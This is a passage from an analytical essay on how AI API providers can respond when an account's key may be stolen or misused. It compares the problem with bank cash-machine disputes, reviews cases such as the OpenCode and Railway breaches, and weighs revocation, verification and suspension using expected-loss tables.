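Accepting every claim of theft would mean treating some offenders as victims. OpenAI asks customers who appeal a ban to give the dates of any suspected compromise. Victims need a way to report this, but offenders can use it to make false claims.

The owner of a suspended account made a claim of this sort in *My account was suspended, what should I do?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI had suspended the account over a high volume of requests that violated its rules on child sexual exploitation, and said it had already sent a warning. The owner replied that they hadn't used the API for some time but had shared the key with a few people and forgotten about it. OpenAI reviewed the appeal and upheld the ban. Outsiders can't judge whether the owner's explanation was true. Even if it was, the people given the key would not have stolen it, and OpenAI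 lists inappropriate key sharing as a reason to close an account.

Claims of theft become less credible the more often they succeed. Suppose a provider has banned 1,000 organizations, of which 50 are victims and 950 are offenders. At first, all the victims and 10 percent of the offenders say that someone stole their key, so 50 of 145 claims are true, or about a third. If the provider restores everyone who says this, more offenders will try it. Once half of the offenders make the claim, only 50 of 525 claims are true, or fewer than one in ten.

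Card companies face the same problem when cardholders dispute purchases they made themselves, which the industry calls first-party fraud. Anderson's evidence from cash machines suggests that false claims can be manageable. American banks had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud, yet misrepresentation by customers cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year.

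That figure may not apply to AI accounts. A bank usually knows who its customer is and can report a false claim to the police. If the operator of a front company used an invented name, a false claim carries almost no risk and could save a valuable account. The sums are also larger, because a thief can run up far higher charges on an API key than they could withdraw from a cash machine in a day.

A banned customer who claims theft is more believable if they reported it before the ban, or if their account shows two years of steady usage and a single day of requests from an unfamiliar network. Such evidence is harder to invent after a ban. But if a rogue employee had sent those requests from a rented server, the provider's records might look exactly the same.

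Accepting a false claim of theft damages the records less than blaming a real victim does. If the provider believes a front company's false claim, it still labels the harmful requests as harmful, but it attributes them to an unknown thief and allows the real offender to continue.

### Who had to prove what at the bank

Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* describes the court case that led to the American rule on disputed withdrawals. Dorothy Judd denied making several withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account, and Citibank said that its systems could not be wrong. The judge held that this placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on Judd, who had no way to examine the bank's computers. American regulators later required banks to refund disputed withdrawals within 30 days unless they could prove attempted fraud.

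British banks told customers who disputed withdrawals that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had taken the money. The Independent's *Lax banks blamed for vanishing cash* reports that banks took some persistent complainants to court for deception. One was a police constable who came home from holiday to find six withdrawals, worth £460, that he didn't remember making. He complained, and his bank had him prosecuted. The trial revealed that the bank had not properly investigated the withdrawals, or 150 to 200 others that customers had disputed. The court still convicted him, but he later won an appeal.

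Suspicion could also fall on a bystander. In another of Anderson's cases, workers at one company took turns going to the cash machine for each other, which meant many of them knew one colleague's PIN. When money disappeared from that colleague's account, the police charged a woman because the colleague's purse had been in her car. The bank insisted that only the genuine card and PIN could have been used, then refused to hand over its security records, and the court acquitted her. If colleagues shared an AI login, a provider would have similar trouble telling which of them had misused it.

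Anderson argued that the British approach also made theft easier, because dishonest employees knew the bank would probably blame the customer. Banks kept no central record of complaints, so they could not see patterns of fraud. His account is the best support for the idea that punishing victims reduces what an enforcer knows, although he did not measure how many customers stopped complaining.

In June 1992, a British minister said that errors affected at most two cash-machine transactions in three million. Some 2,000 people eventually sued 13 banks for £2 million, according to Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015). During the litigation, the official figure rose in steps to 1 in 34,000, about 44 times as high. Anderson's own guess was 1 in 10,000. AI providers' customers have no comparable way to test what providers say about wrongful bans.

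Liability seems to have changed what banks bought for security more than how much they spent. American banks had to bear the losses, but Anderson found that British banks spent more on one expensive item, special hardware to protect PINs. Most American banks used ordinary software instead. He concluded that British banks wanted the hardware mainly so they could point to it when they fought customers' claims. American banks put cameras on cash machines in high-risk areas, which helped them find out who had taken the money.

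### Would a company hide a theft from its provider?

Anthropic's terms require customers to report a suspected compromise promptly, but a company might hesitate. Suppose a thief has used $3,000 of its credit, and the company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that reporting the theft would get it suspended for a week. If a week without the model would cost it $100,000, the expected cost of reporting is $5,000, more than the thief took. The company may therefore prefer to replace the key and say nothing, and the provider would lose one of the few confirmed cases it could learn from.

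No one has shown that companies treat theft victims as offenders, or that reporting a theft makes a suspension more likely. In the post *API Access Blocked Due to Disputed Unauthorized Usage*, a customer revoked a stolen key and reported it to OpenAI, then found that their own product could no longer use the API. This seems to have happened because the thief's charges used up the account's quota, not because the customer reported the theft. But other customers who read such a post may not draw that distinction.

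Staying silent about a theft is also risky, because the provider may find the thief's requests later, and a company that never reported the theft will then look more like an offender. A company that understands this has a good reason to report early, unless it believes the provider won't listen.

### Who pays for stolen AI usage?

The providers' standard contracts make the customer liable for the charges, but practice varies. *Production project hijacked April 23, 200,000+ SEK fraud, 5 open support cases* (Gustafsson, 2026) describes a Swedish wellness company that lost control of its Gemini keys in April. Gustafsson says that Google accepted the company's hijacking appeal early, and that a support agent promised in writing not to suspend the account while the case was open. About an hour and a half after that promise, Google reserved some 29,000 kronor on the company's card, and the next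 day it suspended one of the company's projects again. In June, Google closed one of the billing accounts while the two sides were still disputing a quarter of the loss, which Google had withheld under its "shared security guidelines".

A second small company described its losses in *Unexpected €5k Gemini API spike in under 1 hour*. Google suspended the company's account for suspected hijacking and then reopened it, but the account still showed a debt. Publicity helped two other victims. Johnson (2026) reports in *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* that, after the article came out, Google reimbursed both customers who had spoken on the record.

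| Victim | Stolen usage | Who had borne the cost when last reported |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in Mexico | $82,314 | The customer, since Google had not reduced the bill |
| Swedish wellness company | Over 200,000 kronor | Disputed. Google had issued credits of about 191,000 kronor, but no money had reached the company's bank |
| Company with the one-hour spike | About €5,000 | The customer, with about €4,200 still shown as owed |
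| Johnson's two named sources | Not stated | Google, after publicity |
| Claude users with hijacked logins | Not stated | Anthropic |
| METR | About $600,000 in credits | The model's developer, which had given METR the credits |

Most of these figures come from the victims, and people who received a quick refund have less reason to post about it. The table is therefore weak evidence of how often providers forgive such bills.

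A common principle in the economics of law is that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. Here both the Swedish company and Google could have done something to prevent the loss. The company had left Gemini keys exposed in its application's code and removed them only after the theft. But Gustafsson says Google's monitoring raised an alert about a 16,865-kronor spike and nothing stopped the usage. She also says support agents never told her to revoke the stolen key.

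Google could also protect many customers with one change to its product. Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked credentials, had warned Google that thieves could copy a key from a public webpage and use it to call Gemini. About four months later, on June 19, 2026, the Gemini API began rejecting keys whose owners had not restricted what the keys could be used for. Customers who lost money in the meantime could have protected their own keys, but only Google could change the design. Google still automatically raises spending limits, which can make a theft more expensive before anyone notices it.

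Billing victims for stolen usage may weaken a provider's incentive to stop the theft. In a hypothetical case, stolen usage has a list price of $10,000 and costs the provider $4,000 in computing. The provider makes $6,000 if the victim pays and loses $4,000 if it gives a refund. A provider that lets thefts continue also risks losing the customer, but when customers always pay, it has little financial reason to stop a theft quickly.

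If providers always covered the full loss, some customers would take less care of their keys. Making customers pay a quarter of the loss, as Google did with the Swedish company, gives them a reason to be careful. But without an upper limit, the penalty can be far out of proportion to the mistake. A quarter of the Mexican developers' bill would be about $20,600, more than nine years of their normal spending on Gemini.

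None of these arrangements covers the harm a thief does to outsiders. If someone uses the retailer's key to break into a hospital, a refund settles the retailer's bill but doesn't compensate the hospital.

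## What should a provider do when it suspects an account but cannot tell who is responsible?

The earlier threshold formula covered only two choices, suspending the account or leaving it alone. In practice, a provider can also take milder steps, such as revoking one key or asking the customer what happened. The best choice depends on how likely the harm is and who might be responsible, but a provider can often choose sensibly before it knows who is responsible.

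### Four explanations and seven actions

Suppose the retailer now runs ten programs, each with its own key. The provider notices several thousand requests about breaking into networks, all on the key for a tool that writes product descriptions. They could be a false alarm, such as a security exercise the retailer authorized. If not, an outsider may have stolen the key, an employee or end user may be misusing the tool, or the retailer itself may be responsible.

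The table gives invented losses for each combination of action and explanation, in thousands of dollars over three days. They include losses to the provider, the retailer and outsiders. The last column is based on probabilities of 50, 35, 10 and 5 percent for the four explanations.

| Action | False alarm | Stolen key | Insider or end user | Offending organization | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
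| Watch | 0 | 200 | 60 | 200 | 86 |
| Block the harmful requests | 2 | 120 | 30 | 120 | 52 |
| Slow the key's traffic | 5 | 130 | 45 | 130 | 59 |
| Revoke the key | 8 | 20 | 40 | 180 | 24 |
| Demand verification within a day | 5 | 90 | 50 | 100 | 44 |
| Notify the customer | 1 | 60 | 30 | 210 | 35 |
| Suspend the organization | 150 | 160 | 155 | 10 | 147 |

Revoking the key has an expected loss of $24,000, compared with $86,000 for watching and $147,000 for suspending the retailer. It would do little against an offending organization, which could create another key. But it works well against a thief, and if the alarm was false, the retailer only loses its description tool for a few hours.

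The best response depends on how likely each explanation is. If a false alarm has a probability of 95 percent and the other three explanations have probabilities of 3, 1 and 1 percent, the provider should notify the customer. The expected loss is then about $5,000, half that of revoking the key. If the probability of a false alarm rises above about 99 percent and the other three keep the same proportions, the provider should just watch the account. A raw alert from the detector in the earlier example falls in this range, because fewer than 1 in 100 of its alerts were correct.

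Now suppose the probability that the retailer is the offender rises, while the other explanations keep their original proportions relative to one another. Revoking the key remains best until that probability reaches about 24 percent. Demanding verification is best from there to about 56 percent, and suspension is best above that. These ranges are wide, so the provider needs only rough probabilities.

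The costs matter just as much. If all ten programs shared one key, revoking it would also stop the support assistant. Suppose that outage adds $100,000 to the loss under each of the first three explanations. The expected loss from revocation then rises to $119,000, and notifying the customer becomes the best choice.

A provider can also combine actions. It would normally revoke a key and tell the customer why at the same time.

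### Watching, blocking and slowing

A provider can watch the account to gather evidence, such as whether the odd requests stop when the retailer's office closes. But the harm continues in the meantime, so watching is a poor choice against anyone who moves as fast as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates.

Blocking a single request takes effect immediately and affects nothing else on the account. If the block was a mistake, the customer can usually try again. But an attacker sees the refusal and can rephrase the request, and blocking single requests can't stop a task split into harmless-looking ones.

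A provider can slow traffic by lowering the number of requests a key may send each minute, and it can reverse the change just as quickly. This hurts resellers and companies that collect a model's answers in bulk, because they need volume. It works poorly against an intruder who sends only a small share of an account's requests. In the original example, halving the retailer's traffic at random would stop about 2,000 of the intruder's requests and 498,000 legitimate ones. The customer may also not recognize the limit as a warning. METR's staff, for example, were used to seeing rate-limit errors.

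### Revoking a key

When a provider revokes a key, its servers stop accepting requests signed with it. The thief's copy stops working, and so do the customer's own programs until someone installs a new key. The provider could reactivate the old key after a false alarm, but it would need to be confident that nobody else had a copy.

Customers who have time to prepare can avoid most of the disruption from revoking a key. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, reports advice from the security company Safeguard to create the replacement before revoking the old key, then test that the old key returns an error. But the thief can keep using the old key during the changeover, so a provider that sees an attack in progress may have to revoke it before the customer has a replacement.

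If the description tool has always run on one cloud service, a gentler option is for the provider to temporarily reject requests that use the tool's key from anywhere else. This would stop most thieves without interrupting the tool, unless the retailer had just moved it.

Revoking a key does not stop an intruder who can create another. In CrowdStrike's case, for example, the intruder gained administrator rights over the victim's cloud account. A provider should check for recently created keys and sign out the account's administrators before it treats a theft as over.

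An attack on Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications, shows how much an intruder can gain before a provider revokes access. *Incident Report*, Railway's account of the attack (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), describes how, at 07:28 UTC on October 20, an intruder broke out of the area where Railway builds customers' software and took an internal credential. Railway had meant the credential to work only for builds, but another internal system also accepted it. The intruder used it to read some customers' settings and copy Railway's own code.

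Unusual requests to a storage system alerted an engineer at 13:58, and Railway revoked the credential at 17:28. It thought it had contained the attack and let customers resume building software. But it didn't yet know about the copied code, which the intruder used to find other ways in. Railway removed the intruder at 09:24 the next morning, about 16 hours after the revocation. An AI provider that replaces a stolen key could also wrongly think it had contained an attack if the thief has already found the customer's other passwords.

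### Asking for proof

Step-up verification means requiring extra proof of identity when something looks suspicious. A provider might ask an administrator to log in again with a second device, or ask the company for registration documents. A thief who has only an API key would fail the login check, but a rogue administrator would pass it. Neither check shows who sent the suspicious requests.

Document checks also burden many honest customers. Suppose a provider demands documents from 1,000 organizations, of which 980 are honest and 20 are front companies. If 5 percent of the honest organizations and 70 percent of the front companies fail, 49 honest organizations and 14 front companies fail. More than three-quarters of those that fail are honest, perhaps because the right person was away. Front companies can also recruit people to pass the checks for them, as Qian reports relay suppliers do.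 A person should therefore review a failed check before the provider bans the account.

Asking the customer about the traffic may be more useful than asking for a document. Before revealing what looked odd, the provider could ask which programs and networks used the key on Tuesday. An honest engineer at the retailer would probably list the known programs and leave out the intruder's rented server. A front company would have to guess which part of its activity had attracted attention. Honest customers forget things, though, so an incomplete answer doesn't prove deception.

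### Telling the customer

A notice takes little effort to send and gives a victim a chance to stop the theft. But the provider can't take it back, and an offender who receives one may delete evidence or move to another account. The table therefore lists notifying an offending organization as worse than watching it.

Notices can also go to the wrong person, such as a rogue administrator or a thief who controls the account's email address. OpenAI lets customers add other recipients for notifications, including mailing lists and systems that page staff during an incident. A company could also register a named security contact in advance, with a telephone number that nobody can change through the ordinary login.

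The named contact should have the authority to replace a key at any hour. If the provider could reach such a person quickly, it would have less reason to choose between letting a theft continue for a day and suspending the account for a day. Under Anthropic's system for customer-held monitoring records, the customer has to be ready to respond anyway, because nobody else receives the alert.

### Suspending the organization

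Suspension stops nearly everything on the account at once, which makes it the best response to a front company. Its main weakness is that the damage can outlast the suspension. On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway in an automated sweep. TechRadar reports that Google lifted the suspension nine minutes after the incident began. But according to webhosting.today's timeline (2026), Railway did not start processing its customers' deployments again until 03:59 UTC the next day, and it fully resolved the incident at 07:58.

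Railway lost servers, storage and networks, which take longer to restore than access to a model. Even so, a provider should also count the customer's recovery time before calling a suspension brief.

### What a card issuer would do

A provider can revoke a key and keep the organization's account open, much as a card issuer handles a stolen card number. When the issuer sees a suspicious payment, it can decline it and ask the cardholder whether they made it. If they didn't, the issuer cancels the card and sends a new one, but leaves the account open. The thief can no longer use the stolen number, and the customer keeps their money and credit history.

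Cardholders can usually answer the question more easily than a company with ten programs can. Cards are also easier to replace than keys, because card networks can pass the new number to shops that charge the card regularly. A company that has copied one key into a dozen programs has to find every copy.

### The OpenCode breach

In October 2026, providers had to deal with many exposed keys at once. OpenCode makes a coding tool that works with many companies' models. Its optional Console service stores a team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so members can use the models without seeing the keys. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that an intruder reached an old OpenCode system on the night of October 16.

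OpenCode emailed the affected users the next morning and told them to revoke their keys, which it said "may have been exposed". It said these users made up 1.4 percent of Console users but did not say how many there were. It linked the breach to "a large-scale distillation attack" but did not explain the connection.

Users had to revoke their keys with the AI providers. Deleting a key from OpenCode's Console removed only OpenCode's copy, so a thief's copy still worked. A spending limit in Console did not help, because the thief could send requests straight to the provider. The instructions were easy to confuse because Anthropic's own key management site is called the Claude Console, and deleting a key there does revoke it, according to Anthropic's *What should I do if I suspect my API key has been compromised?*

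Anthropic revoked suspect keys itself instead of leaving this to its customers. 凤凰网's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's Lydia Hallie as saying that the company had revoked every Claude key suspected of leaking. The article appeared on October 18, so Anthropic acted within about two days of the breach. This is Anthropic's own account, and it doesn't include the number of keys revoked.

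Some victims had already lost money, and the losses that The Hacker News collected from users ranged from $168 to $1,700. According to *OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026), some users received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenCode, which had lost their keys, told them about the breach.

The same article describes a user who had about €200 in unexpected Google charges and whose project Google had suspended for "excessive abuse". FintecDaily's *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (2026) reports that stolen usage triggered fraud controls that shut down a victim's live Google Cloud account, possibly in the same case. If these users are right, Google cut off at least one victim's project, while Anthropic cut off only the exposed keys. Google may not yet have known about the breach when it acted.

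A provider with a list of exposed keys can decide whether to revoke them without working out who is behind each account. Suppose a theft costs $600 on average and replacing a key takes $60 of an engineer's time. Revoking every exposed key is worthwhile if thieves would otherwise use more than one in ten of them. If live products depend on some of the keys, an unexpected outage could cost far more than $60. The provider might give the customers who run those products an hour's notice before revoking their keys, unless the keys already show signs of theft.

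*Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that six suppliers, including OpenCode, LiteLLM and Railway, told customers about leaked secrets between October 14 and 21. Railway believes its intruder wanted AI keys to sell to covert relays, and estimates that no more than about 100,000 workspaces were affected.

The stolen Railway keys led to about $740,000 of unauthorized usage. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Railway pagará 740.000 dólares por claves de IA robadas* that Railway would pay for it and that its report set out the refunds for each provider. OpenRouter declined to give refunds, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. A customer whose key leaked through a supplier may therefore depend on that supplier's willingness to pay.

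### Making the next case easier to solve

Customers and providers can do a lot before an alert to narrow down the explanations. The availability column lists only some examples.

| Control | What it helps to establish | Availability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each application | Which program's key sent the requests | Anthropic's workspaces, and projects at OpenAI and Google | One careless supplier may store all the keys |
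| Short-lived credentials tied to a program | Whether the requests came from that program | Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds | An intruder inside the program can keep getting new ones |
| Network restrictions | Whether the sender was on the customer's network | Google's API keys | Insiders and hijacked agents may be on that network too |
| Spending limits | Little about the sender, but they can cap the loss | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer limits or alerts | Limits can act late, and an intruder with enough access can remove them |
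| Identifiers for end users | Which user of a product sent a request | OpenAI and Anthropic accept them | The customer can omit or invent them |
| Scanning for leaked keys | Whether a key was public before the odd requests began | OpenAI scans and disables the keys it finds | Scanning can't find a key that a thief took from a private system |

Unlike an ordinary key, a short-lived credential soon becomes useless to a thief. The cloud platform confirms which program is running, and the program exchanges that confirmation for a credential that may last only an hour. By contrast, Heaton says the administrator credentials at Zeabur, a small hosting company, never expired and hadn't changed since January 2024, and that Zeabur missed them when it replaced others after a breach in August. In October, an intruder used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million stored settings from 321,810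 accounts.

Automatic scanning for exposed API keys lets a provider act without suspecting the customer. OpenAI says it immediately disables a key it detects on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. This may break the customer's app without warning, but anyone who finds the key could otherwise use it, so theft is much more likely than with an ordinary key.

These controls can change which action is best. Suppose the retailer's key works only from the retailer's own network, and only one thief in twenty could get around that restriction. If the provider sees the same suspicious requests, the probability of a stolen key falls from 35 percent to about 3 percent, and the other explanations become more likely. With the losses in the first table, the best action is then to block the harmful requests, which has an expected loss of about $18,000, compared with $26,000 for revoking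 the key.

### Appeals that work during an emergency

The retailer's $150,000 loss in the first table assumes that a mistaken suspension lasts three days. If a faster appeals process cut this to 15 hours, about as long as Belo waited in April, the loss might fall to about $31,000. The provider could then justify suspending the retailer at about a 10 percent chance that it was the offender, instead of 56 percent. Fast appeals are therefore fairer to customers and also help a provider act against offenders sooner. This works only if the customer can also recover quickly once its access returns.

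Anthropic requires banned users to log in to reach its appeal form, and says its responses are currently slower than normal. Requiring a login stops strangers from appealing on someone else's behalf, but it could also shut out a victim whose login a thief has taken over. A contact registered in advance would give that victim another way to appeal. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, though it may restrict what they can export depending on the violation.

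An appeal works best if the reviewer has new evidence, such as the customer's own login records. In its first notice, the provider should ask for those records, set a deadline for sending them, and state whether it suspects the organization or someone using the organization's access. Belo could not know what evidence would help, because its notice didn't name the policy.

The provider could also make suspensions expire after a day unless a person renews them. Customers would then regain access even if their appeals were forgotten. If an account seemed likely to cause severe harm, the provider could instead keep it suspended until a person approved its return.

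### Sharing warnings without spreading mistakes

A thief who has stolen keys to several companies' models can switch between them, so one provider's discovery may help the others. OpenCode notified Anthropic, OpenAI and Google after its breach. A list of exposed keys is among the safest things to share, because each provider can check it against its own records and the usual remedy is just to replace the key.

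Sharing a verdict such as "this company is an offender" is much riskier. Suppose each of three providers, working independently, has a 1 in 20 chance of wrongly banning the retailer over the same incident. The chance that all three do so is 1 in 8,000. If the second and third providers copy the first, the chance rises to 1 in 20, and a wrongly banned retailer can't move its support assistant to either of the other providers' models while it appeals.

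Other providers' bans can also make the mistake look confirmed. The first provider may hear that two others have banned the retailer and reject its appeal, without realizing that both relied on its own warning. Providers should therefore state in each shared warning who made the original observation and what they saw.

A provider could tell other providers that one address used forty unrelated companies' keys on Tuesday, and describe those companies as probable victims. The other providers could then look for the address in their own traffic. The warning should have an expiry date, since an innocent customer may be using the same address a month later. If the first provider changes its mind, it needs to tell everyone who received the warning, including any company that has passed it on.
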